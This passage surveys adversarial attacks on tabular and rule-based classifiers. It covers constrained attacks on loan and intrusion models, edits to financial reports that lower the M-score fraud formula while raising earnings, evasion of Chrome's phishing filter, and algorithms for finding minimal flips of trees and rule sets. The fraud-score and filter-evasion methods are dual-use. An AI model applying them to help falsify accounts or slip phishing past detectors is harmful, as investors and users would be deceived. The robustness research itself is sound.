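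*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear account "currently generally accepted" but disputed it. It argued that a boundary can separate the classes well and still be tilted so that it runs close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method finds every joint along a straight line through the input space. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, with more joints between them than in a random direction. This refutes the idea that the network is a single linear model near the input. FGSM can still work, because it only needs the slopes to point roughly the right way.

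Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) shifted the focus from the shape of the model to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to reverse. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let f be a pattern scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pattern is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

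If a column's average product with y is 0.05 and an attacker can shift the column by 0.1, the attack can lower the average to −0.05, so that the column points to the wrong class. A column with an average of 0.5 would still have 0.4. Training only for accuracy rewards using both columns, and many weak columns together give the attacker the large sum derived above.

To support the argument, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a small adversarial change that made a standard network assign it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes. This also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models that learn from similar data will pick up similar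 patterns. In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the images to contain mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network.

Later work accepted parts of this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that many brittle patterns are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) revived a version of the pockets idea. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether an edit that fooled the original also moved the copies'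 average output. An edit that did so probably used a pattern in the data, and they called any other edit a bug of that one network. Weak attacks often found bugs, while stronger ones mostly used patterns.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with rebuilt images. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network but only 2.0% for one trained normally on the rebuilt images. Removing brittle patterns from the data therefore does much less than Ilyas and colleagues' result had suggested. The mislabelled training set is still good evidence that some attacks exploit real patterns, but no single explanation from these years covers every case.

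### Attacks on current tabular models

The gradient shows which way to move a loan record but says nothing about whether the new record could exist. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), dealt with this by turning each constraint into a penalty. In LCLD, a dataset of about 1.2 million loans, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is

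min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A record with a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 6, with 4 for the term and 2 for the accounts. A record that could exist has a penalty of 0.

Their gradient attack, CAPGD, raises the loss minus the penalty. After each step it recalculates features that must equal a formula, and it halves the step size when progress stalls. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. An earlier constrained attack with a fixed schedule of step sizes left the accuracy of RLN, one of the networks tested, at 68.3% on LCLD, the same as before the attack, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2% with the same budget. Where CAPGD fails, the full attack, CAA, runs a slower genetic search called MOEVA, which needs no gradient.

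Attacks can move an input by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. With features that run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change one feature by half its range, or 28 features by about 0.09 each. The reported accuracy covers only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans that borrowers failed to repay. An attack that produces an impossible record counts as a failure.

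In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA to compare more than 200 models based on five types of neural network. Without special training, the five types had similar accuracy on LCLD, between 66% and 70%. After the attack, STG still had 53.6% accuracy, while the other four had between 0% and 8%. A bank choosing among them by ordinary accuracy could not have predicted this difference. For models with ordinary training, the results of attacks that ignored the constraints also had no clear relation to robustness against realistic edits.

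CTU, a dataset for detecting traffic from hijacked computers, has 756 features and 360 constraints. CAPGD flipped no classifications on it, but the genetic search cut the accuracy of two networks, TabNet from 96% to 0% and VIME from 95% to 41%. The search lowered RLN's accuracy only from 98% to 94%, but ten times as many search rounds lowered it to zero. Two other networks stayed at 95% throughout, which could mean that they are robust or that the search is still too weak.

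Adversarial training helped in many cases. On LCLD, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it lowered STG's accuracy on untouched records from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet scored 0% on untouched loans and 99.5% on untouched phishing addresses after the training. Because these figures cover only one class, TabNet may have learned to give almost every case the same answer, so its 91.8% accuracy under attack on phishing addresses is weak evidence of robustness.

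More recent work studies tabular foundation models, which are large networks that are trained in advance on synthetic tables and need no further training for a new task. The user supplies a few thousand labelled rows, called the context, together with the row to classify, and the model predicts its label. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the context rows, while TabICLv2 behaves as if it compared the new row with the average of each class.

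*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports CAA attacks on TabPFNv2 and TabICL at the usual budget of 0.5. The attacker knew the model's weights and context but couldn't alter either. The table shows percent accuracy on the attacked class before and after CAA. URL contains web addresses, and WIDS contains records of intensive-care patients.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
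|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
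| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. Their figures support this only in comparison with the best specialised models. On LCLD, both foundation models did better under attack than four of the five ordinary networks, and on URL they beat three of the five. WIDS was the only dataset on which they did worse than most.

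An attacker without access to the foundation model can compute the edits on another model. Edits computed on VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% on LCLD, about as low as attacking it directly. The attack was less effective when the attacker used TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the context, and the target kept 46% accuracy. To defend the models, the researchers replaced rows in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. This raised accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% for TabPFNv2 on LCLD and from 20.2% to 75.6% for TabICL on URL, without changing the weights.

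In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with random noise. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, where all three classify more than 99% of unedited rows correctly. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its output probabilities, used PGD to edit rows against the imitation, and then tested the edited rows on the original model. The L∞ budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations.

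On N-BaIoT with a budget of 0.50, the edits flipped 64.7% of the rows that XGBoost had classified correctly, while noise flipped 26.1%. For TabPFN-2.5, the largest lead over noise was 54 percentage points, at a budget of 0.30. For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, however, PGD's lead over noise was 35 points at the smallest budget but less than one point at the largest. A high success rate at the largest budget therefore shows that TabICL is fragile in general, but is little evidence of the attack's skill. The attacker could also change all 75 or 114 features freely, so some of the edited rows may describe traffic that no computer could send.

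### Scores without a slope

FGSM, PGD and CAPGD all need a score that responds to tiny changes, and the bank's rule "IF debt > 0.60 THEN decline" doesn't provide one. For the applicant with a debt of 0.63, lowering debt by 0.001 doesn't change the decision, and neither does a tiny change in income or late payments, so every slope is zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, and returns the application unchanged, although lowering debt by 0.03 would get it approved. PGD does the same unless it starts from a random point. With a budget of 0.05, one random start in five has a debt of 0.60 or less and is approved by chance.

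Random forests and XGBoost consist of the same kind of yes-or-no tests, so Djilani and colleagues couldn't run CAPGD on them. The genetic search alone caused the drops in the table for those two models, including XGBoost's from 67.9% to 10.3% on LCLD.

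## What attackers gain by flipping a score

The genetic search that got past XGBoost works by trial and error, so an attacker needs a reason to keep trying. People often have one with scoring systems, whereas hardly anyone gains from making a program mislabel a photo of a koala. A loan applicant, for example, fills in much of the form, gets the loan only if the score falls on the right side of the cut-off, and can usually apply again after a refusal.

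Repeated attempts help even an applicant who knows nothing about the model. The applicant at (0.63, 0.38, 0.10) had an 8% chance of approval when the three figures contained random errors of up to 0.06. If that person submits ten forms, each with its own random errors, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An applicant who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than that.

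### What an attacker needs

An attacker must know enough about the model to choose an edit, control the features involved, and keep whatever made the attack worthwhile.

| Attacker | Inputs under their control | What the edit must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | figures the bank doesn't check | the loan itself |
| Company filing its accounts | most figures, as long as the totals add up | higher reported earnings |
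| Author of a phishing page | text, links and code | a page that looks genuine and collects passwords |
| Network intruder | size and number of their own packets | an intrusion that still works |

An attacker can read a published formula directly, but one who sees only the decisions has to learn about it through queries. Dyrmishi and colleagues list rate limits, delays and detection systems among the obstacles to this. Of the 61 attacks in their review, 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and 6 assume partial knowledge. Yet only four of the 53 studies focus on efficiency, which includes the number of queries.

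How hard it is to change a feature depends on who checks it. An applicant can understate a debt by 1,500 euros with a few keystrokes if the bank relies on the form, but has to pay off 1,500 euros if the bank looks the debt up in a credit register. Lying also risks prosecution, which no distance measure includes.

The easiest edit would often defeat the attacker's purpose. A phisher could get past many filters by removing the password box, but the page would then collect no passwords. A company could lower its fraud score by reporting less profit, but it manipulated its accounts to report more.

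### A published fraud formula

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) studied that last conflict in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*. Their main target was the M-score, a linear formula that investors and researchers have used since the 1990s to look for manipulated earnings. Business students used it to identify trouble at Enron a year before the company collapsed. Anyone can calculate the score from a company's annual report, which the company writes itself.

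The M-score is −4.84 plus a weighted sum of eight ratios:

| Ratio | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DSRI | 0.920 | unpaid customer bills relative to sales, compared with last year |
| GMI | 0.528 | last year's gross margin compared with this year's |
| AQI | 0.404 | share of less tangible assets, compared with last year |
| SGI | 0.892 | sales compared with last year |
| DEPI | 0.115 | last year's depreciation rate compared with this year's |
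| SGAI | −0.172 | overheads compared with last year |
| LVGI | −0.327 | debt relative to assets, compared with last year |
| TATA | 4.679 | net income minus cash from operations, divided by total assets |

If nothing changes from one year to the next, the first seven ratios all equal 1. If all the profit also arrives as cash, TATA is 0 and the score is −2.48. A score above −1.78 suggests that the company is probably manipulating its earnings.

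TATA has by far the largest weight. Suppose a company scores −1.70, just above the cut-off. If TATA falls by 0.05 and the other ratios stay the same, the score falls by 4.679 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23, to about −1.93, and the company no longer looks suspicious. For a company with total assets of 100 million dollars, that fall in TATA means reporting 5 million dollars less in profit not yet received as cash. Adding 5 million dollars of such profit would raise the score by about 0.23.

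The attacker is a company that wants a lower M-score and higher earnings per share (EPS), which is net income minus preferred dividends, divided by the number of common shares. These goals conflict because higher net income raises EPS but also raises TATA, and therefore the M-score, unless cash rises too.

The accounts must also balance, so changing one figure changes every total above it. Raff and colleagues worked with accountants and a lawyer to list combinations of changes that keep the books consistent. If X holds the reported figures, with one row per year, the altered figures are

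X + X ⊙ PA, with |P| ≤ ε.

Each row of A is one permitted combination, and P sets how much the attacker uses it each year. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so every change is a percentage of the original figure. The budgets ranged from 5% to 40%, which the researchers considered realistic because a real fraud had changed a figure by more than 70%.

The M-score is linear in its ratios but not in the accounts, because most of the ratios divide this year's figures by last year's. An edit that improves this year's score can also worsen next year's. The one-step solution for linear scores therefore doesn't work, so Raff and colleagues searched with PGD instead. When they targeted only the M-score, EPS usually fell too. When they targeted only EPS, the M-score usually rose, and both goals were met in at most 13% of cases. Targeting the average of the two goals met both in at most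 4%.

Their own method, MVMO, shifts the effort to whichever goal is doing worse. Let Δ be the change in a goal since the start, with the sign chosen so that negative is good for the attacker. At each step, the method

1. shrinks each change to χ = sign(Δ) · log(|Δ| + 1), so that a goal measured in large numbers can't dominate;
2. gives each goal a weight proportional to e^χ, so that the worse goal gets more;
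3. adds up the weighted values of χ and moves the accounts in the direction that lowers the total;
4. returns any change that exceeds the budget to its limit.

Suppose a trial edit raises EPS by 9 dollars and the M-score by 0.5. These changes count as −9 and +0.5, where negative values mean progress. Their plain average is −4.25, which suggests progress even though the company now looks more suspicious. MVMO converts the changes to −2.30 and +0.41 and weights them at 6% and 94%. The total is +0.24, so the edit counts as a failure and the next step focuses mainly on the M-score.

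Raff and colleagues tested this on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed cases of fraud.

| Budget | Both goals met | Average change in M-score | Average change in EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | −9% | +33% |
| 10% | 61% | −12% | +43% |
| 20% | 66% | −14% | +52% |
| 40% | 64% | −16% | +58% |

They conclude that in about half of cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100 to 200% and cut its fraud score by 15%, and that in the other half it could achieve only one of these goals. This split matches the results at the smallest budget, where EPS rose in 77% of cases and the M-score fell in 70%, so about 49% met both goals and another 49% met exactly one.

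Raff and colleagues divide each change in earnings by the average size of the old and new values, so their percentages aren't ordinary growth rates. On this measure, tripled earnings count as a rise of 100%. The maximum is 200%, which any company reaches by turning a loss into a profit, even of one cent. The most successful attacks produced rises of 100 to 200%, but the averages in the table are much lower. For a profitable company, a rise of 58% on this measure equals ordinary growth of about 81%.

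A 15% fall in the M-score would take a company from −1.70 to below the cut-off of −1.78. But the study counted an attack as a success if it lowered the score at all, even for a company already below the cut-off. It therefore shows that companies can lower their score while reporting higher earnings, but it doesn't report what share of them would change classification.

The success rates are also minimums. Raising the budget from 20% to 40% lowered the rate from 66% to 64%, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so the search must have missed some attacks.

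Raff and colleagues consider the formula fairly robust compared with deep networks and attribute this to its small number of ratios. That fits the earlier result that the worst-case change to a linear score grows with the number of features. The conflict between the attacker's goals probably also contributes, since an attacker who cared only about the M-score could lower it far more often.

A second fraud formula, the S-score, would have offered little protection. It uses three ratios, and edits designed without considering the S-score still lowered it in 53 to 56% of cases, partly because it gives a weight of −33 to profit relative to assets, so inflated profits make a company look more honest. When the S-score was included, the search met all three goals in 43 to 63% of cases. Auditors, journalists and investors can still catch a company that beats both formulas, and the attack does not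 help the company pass an audit.

### Loans, network traffic and phishing pages

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) tested MoEvA2, the genetic search that CAA later adopted, on credit scoring. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of attempts against an undefended model, counting only records that met the dataset's constraints. Retraining the model on attacked records reduced the success rate to 82%, adding constraints that every edit had to satisfy reduced it to 80%, and combining the two defences reduced it to 77%.

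An intruder may need much less than a genetic search. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, made malicious network connections look more ordinary by blending each one with the average harmless connection:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

μ is the average harmless connection, and ε is the fraction of the way the attacker moves towards it, not a distance. The attacker doesn't need gradients or queries to the model, only an idea of what normal traffic looks like. The attack could change 23 of the 29 features, but it kept packet counts as whole numbers and left features such as the protocol unchanged.

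The researchers mixed 15,000 altered connections with 15,000 harmless ones and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. XGBoost began at 0.997. Moving the altered connections 10% of the way to the average lowered its F1 only to 0.970, but at 15% it fell to 0.692. At 20%, F1 was 0.619 and the model caught 45% of the attacks. F1 recovered to 0.820 at 40% before falling again, so larger changes didn't always help the intruder. Atif and Ali suggest, but didn't test, that the altered connections cross the thresholds of different trees at different points along the way.

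They ran the same attack on RoBERTa, a language model that reads each connection as a line of text. Its F1 never fell below 0.888 in the valid range, though it processed connections about 5,800 times more slowly. The comparison is weak evidence of how either model would hold up against a determined attacker, because blending follows a single straight path and doesn't search for a model's weak points. No one sent the altered connections over a real network to check that the intrusions still worked.

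Phishing gives a more complete example because the researchers edited actual web pages. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked the filter that Google's Chrome browser used at the time. The filter was itself a set of 2,130 weighted rules, each requiring one or more features, such as a password box or a particular word. It added up the weights of the rules a page satisfied, converted the total to a score between 0 and 1, and blocked the page if the score was 0.5 or above.

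The filter ran inside the browser, so everyone who installed Chrome had a copy. Google had disguised the features with a hash function, which turns text into a code that is hard to reverse. Lei and colleagues hashed words and links from real websites, compared the results with the codes in the browser, and identified 878 of the 995 features in about 12 hours.

They then edited the 305 phishing pages that the filter had caught, without changing how the pages looked or worked. All 305 got past the filter at each of three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker who knew the rules and weights changed an average of 1.3 features per page, and one who knew only the rules changed 6.0. The third attacker knew neither but could see the score, and needed an average of 5.0 changes for 298 of the pages. The other seven each took at least 543 additions. Even so, editing a page took less than a second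 on average.

Lei and colleagues also proposed comparing each new page with phishing pages the filter had recently caught. This check flagged all 915 edited pages, but it works only after the filter has caught a similar page. Google later changed its system, and Miao (2023) describes a newer version in which a phishing page must get past two classifiers.

### Whether real attackers work this way

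These success rates don't measure how often anyone attacks a scoring system. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues brought together researchers from universities and industry to look at how attacks happen in practice. They could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

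*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to intrusion detection. An outsider can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it, and strong correlations between network features leave few workable edits. The paper considers simple blind changes the most practical attack, and regards most defences against gradient attacks as using too many resources for the protection they give.

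Attackers don't need gradients, which only make the search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random small changes and keep the best one. The attacks on the credit model, the intrusion detector and the phishing filter all worked without gradients. Real phishing pages have also evaded a detector in commercial use, and Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, including Apruzzese, studied how people respond to them in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023).

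An applicant who reads the rule "debt > 0.60" knows which number to change, so the absence of gradient attacks does not make rule-based models safe.

The objection still matters for estimating losses. Google's filter missed 2,695 of the 3,000 phishing pages that Lei and colleagues tried before they edited any, so most phishers had no reason to attack it. The 100% success rate on the remaining pages shows what a motivated attacker could do, but a bank or browser maker also needs to know how many attackers would try.

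### Publishing a readable model

The phishing results suggest that hiding a model's weights offers only a little protection. Hiding them raised the number of edits needed from about one to six, but every page still evaded detection. Secrecy is weak protection when attackers can run the model on their own computers and test as many pages as they like.

Secrecy works better when each attempt is slow. At one application a month, the ten tries needed to find the bank's debt limit would take most of a year. A company gets only one try a year, when it files its annual report, so a secret formula for detecting fraud would be hard to learn by trial and error. If the formula is published, the company can test thousands of versions of its report before filing one.

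However, an edit designed for a published model may fail against another. Lei and colleagues tried their edited pages on a second filter, from the security company Bitdefender, which had caught 32 of the original pages. It caught all 32 of the versions made with full knowledge of Google's weights, but only 16 of those made with the rules alone and 6 of those made without either. Attackers with full knowledge made small edits that exploited Google's filter in particular, while less informed attackers made broader changes. The result is only suggestive because it rests on 32 pages, but it supports checking important cases with a second, different model.

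How much publishing the rules helps a dishonest applicant depends mainly on which features the bank verifies. Suppose the bank takes debt and late payments from a credit register and only income from the application form. It will refuse an applicant with a debt of 0.63 whatever income they claim, even if they have read the rules. But an applicant with acceptable debts and an income of 0.38 can get the loan by overstating their income by 0.02, so the bank should check claimed incomes just above the limit.

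Publication also helps honest applicants see what they need to change and lets outsiders look for weaknesses. Raff and colleagues hope that, because linear fraud models are simple, researchers will be able to prove limits on how far a company can manipulate them. Regulators would then know where to look first. Some disclosure will be compulsory anyway. According to the Bank of Finland, users of high-risk AI systems in the EU must explain decisions to affected people who ask.

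### What the EU AI Act requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life, and providers must state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it must resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, it must include protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

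*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction between natural and adversarial changes. A test with random noise covers only natural changes.

Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but the article doesn't set a distance measure, a maximum edit size or a minimum robust accuracy. Until those benchmarks and methods exist, two banks could both report a robust model after testing against very different edits. It is also arguable whether the wording covers loan applicants who lie on the form, since they are authorised to submit it. However, a false figure chosen to mislead the model fits the description of an adversarial example well.

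The duties apply to systems that score individuals for credit, and to those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also lists systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. According to a recital of the Act, credit scores affect people's access to money, housing and electricity, and scoring can lead to discrimination.

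According to a Mondaq article on high-risk AI in finance, a system is not high-risk if its main purpose is to detect financial fraud, and anti-money-laundering systems are usually not high-risk either, unless they also assess creditworthiness. The M-score would therefore fall outside these duties because it detects fraud, and also because it scores companies. The Act selects systems by the harm they could do to people, so Article 15's requirement to resist attacks does not cover some of the models that attackers have most reason to target.

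None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

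## Finding the smallest change that flips a rule-based model

Rules have no gradient for an attack program to follow, but their thresholds are all visible. If the rules form a single decision tree, an attacker can use those thresholds to calculate exactly the smallest change that flips the classification, without trial and error.

### Every leaf is a box

Each test on the path to a leaf limits the range of one feature, so the rows that reach that leaf form a box in feature space. If the bank's tree tests debt, then income, then late payments, it has four leaves.

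| Leaf | Debt | Income | Late payments | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.60 | any | any | decline |
| 2 | at most 0.60 | below 0.40 | any | decline |
| 3 | at most 0.60 | at least 0.40 | at least 0.30 | decline |
| 4 | at most 0.60 | at least 0.40 | below 0.30 | approve |

The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every possible applicant. An edit flips the answer only if it moves the applicant into a box with a different answer. The shortest way into a box is to move each feature that lies outside its range to the nearest end of that range and leave the others alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write the range of feature t as running from lₜ to rₜ. The change that feature t needs is then

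- 0 if xₜ is within the range;
- xₜ − rₜ if xₜ is too high;
- lₜ − xₜ if xₜ is too low.

The distance to the box is the size of this list of changes under the chosen distance measure. The minimal perturbation is the smallest such distance among the leaves that give a different answer.

An applicant has debt 0.70, income 0.30 and late payments 0.35. (Late payments must be a share of bills here, because 0.35 would be three and a half payments on the earlier scale.) Only leaf 4 leads to approval. Reaching it requires debt to fall by 0.10, income to rise by 0.10, and late payments to fall by just over 0.05, since exactly 0.30 still fails the test. The minimal perturbation is therefore 0.10 under L∞, just over 0.25 under L1, just over 0.15 under L2, and 3 under L0. Programs handle "just over" by adding a small margin, such as 0.0001.

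An approved applicant loses the loan by moving into any of three boxes. An applicant with debt 0.50, income 0.45 and late payments 0.10 would lose it if debt rose by just over 0.10, income fell by just over 0.05, or late payments rose by 0.20. The income change is the smallest. Reversing an approval never requires changing more than one feature, though reversing a rejection can require changing three.

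The choice of distance can also decide which box is nearest. Suppose the bank adds a second route to approval for anyone whose debt is at most 0.48. The refused applicant could then qualify by lowering debt by 0.22 and changing nothing else. This is a smaller change than the old route requires under L0 (1 feature instead of 3) and L1 (0.22 instead of 0.25). The old route still requires the smaller change under L2 and L∞, so a robustness test that used only those two distances would miss the effect of the new route.

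### What the calculation costs

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues goes through the tree once:

1. Start at the root with a box that contains every possible row.
2. At each test, cut the box at the threshold and pass one part down each branch.
3. At each leaf with a different answer, calculate the distance from the row to the box.
4. Keep the smallest distance.

For a tree with n nodes and d features, the time needed to find the smallest change is proportional to n × d. With 1,000 leaves and 20 features, the program compares about 20,000 ranges per applicant, which takes an ordinary computer a moment.

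For L∞, a shorter version runs in time proportional to n alone. It keeps a running distance down the tree instead of a box. When a branch leads to the other side of a threshold from the applicant, the running distance becomes the larger of its current value and the applicant's gap to that threshold. On the refused applicant's path to leaf 4, the gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, so the running distance ends at 0.10.

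*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the n × d method in two stages, for all the usual distances. The program first computes the boxes for a tree, then reuses them for every row. A bank could run all its past applications through this and get a single tree's exact robust accuracy on them for any budget, without having to trust that an attack was strong enough.

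Features that can't change are easy to handle, because the program skips every leaf that would require changing them. Whole-number features are simple too, because the program can round each change up to the next valid value. Linked features are harder, because the box method moves each feature separately and could lower a total debt without lowering any of the debts that add up to it.

Chen and colleagues also suggest testing one feature at a time, and they call a feature unimportant if changing it alone can't change the answer. Such a feature can still matter in combination with others. For the refused applicant, debt, income and late payments would all count as unimportant, because each has to change together with the other two to flip the decision.

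### Getting into a rule set and getting out of one

Each rule in a rule set also defines a box, but these boxes can overlap. If the rules approve loans, a rejected applicant needs to satisfy only one of them. The smallest change that flips the decision is the smallest distance the formula gives across all the rules.

Someone who wants out has a harder problem. A fraudster whose payment matches a set of fraud rules must end up outside every box at once, which means breaking at least one condition in each rule. The bank's two approval routes show how this works on a small scale. An applicant with debt 0.45, income 0.45 and late payments 0.10 satisfies both rules. Breaking the new rule requires a debt above 0.48. Breaking the old one requires a debt above 0.60, an income below 0.40 or late payments of at least 0.30. That leaves three combinations (all but the 0.20 are "just over"):

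| Edit | L0 | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt +0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Debt +0.03, income −0.05 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Debt +0.03, late payments +0.20 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With m rules of k conditions each, there can be kᵐ ways to choose one condition to break in every rule. Some of these combinations fail because the conditions conflict. For instance, raising debt to stop one rule from applying might trigger another that requires high debt.

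Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) show in *Interpretable DNFs* that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. If k rules each have k conditions, all on different yes-or-no features, then a rule set for the cases that none of them cover needs kᵏ rules. That is 27 for three rules, 3,125 for five and ten billion for ten.

In general, getting out is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the rule set, would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. The standard member of that family is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can all be true together. This clause fails only when a is false, b is true and c is false. Turn that failure into a rule, with a feature above 0.5 standing for "true":

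```
IF a ≤ 0.5 AND b > 0.5 AND c ≤ 0.5 THEN flag
```

With one such rule for each clause, a row matches no rule exactly when it makes every clause true. Such a row is a falsifying assignment of the formula that joins the rules with OR. Deciding whether one exists is as hard as 3-SAT, so finding the nearest one is at least that hard.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares model types on nine questions a user might ask, including which changes would flip an answer and how close a case is to a given class. All nine have fast algorithms for decision trees. None has a fast algorithm for rule sets, rule lists, random forests or boosted trees, unless every problem in NP also has one. In a rule list, finding the smallest change that flips the answer can be hard in both directions, because the fifth rule, for example, decides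 a row only if the row satisfies that rule and fails the four before it.

As noted earlier, trees, lists and sets can always be converted into one another, but the resulting tree can be enormous. Given these results, a fast way to turn every rule set into a tree would make the hard questions about rule sets easy, because they could be answered using the tree.

Short rule sets avoid this problem, because a computer can completely check a rule set that a loan officer can read in a minute. Five rules with three conditions each give 243 combinations and ten give 59,049, so a program can try them all. Twenty rules give about 3.5 billion, which makes it worth using a solver that discards hopeless combinations early. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no features, the total length of a rule set limits the number of minimal changes that flip the prediction, however many other columns the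 table has.

The methods for ensembles described below can also work on longer rule sets. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), a program can convert any rule set into an equivalent random forest in time proportional to the rule set's length. The reverse conversion can produce a vastly larger model.

### Short explanations mean few edits

Cooper and colleagues also prove a direct link between readability and L0. A set of features explains a decision if fixing their values fixes the answer, whatever the other features are. If every decision of a model has an explanation with at most k features, then changing at most k features can flip any decision. This is because any row with the other answer has such an explanation, and copying the values of those features into the original row gives it that answer.

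Under the bank's original rules, three features are enough to explain an approval, so any refused applicant could get a loan by changing at most three features. Likewise, four edits are always enough to flip the prediction of a tree of depth four, even if the table has 500 columns. The result doesn't limit how large the edits must be, so a short rule list can still be robust under L∞. A model that flips after few edits also doesn't necessarily have short explanations. For example, a rule based on whether the count of "yes" answers is odd or even flips after a single edit, but explaining its answer takes every feature.

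*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses the same L0 measure of robustness, the smallest number of features that must change to flip a decision. It represents random forests as logical circuits and uses the circuits to find the flips that change the fewest features.

### Why ensembles are harder than trees

An attacker who faces a hundred trees can't treat them one by one, because an edit that flips one tree may undo the flip in another. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that vote on one feature. The feature is 11, all three trees answer +1, and the attacker can move it by up to 2, so anywhere from 9 to 13. One tree switches to −1 at values of 10 or less, another switches above 12, and the last has its threshold at 17, out of reach. The attacker can flip either of the trees within reach, but no number is both at most 10 and above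 12. Two votes for +1 always remain, so the ensemble is robust even though two of its three trees aren't. (The same researchers train ensembles whose thresholds lie too far apart for such clashes, which makes them fast to verify.)

Finding the smallest change that flips an ensemble's prediction means choosing one leaf from each tree so that all the chosen boxes share at least one point, the total score has the opposite sign, and the shared region is as close as possible to the original row. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each, there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations, most of them impossible because their boxes share no point.

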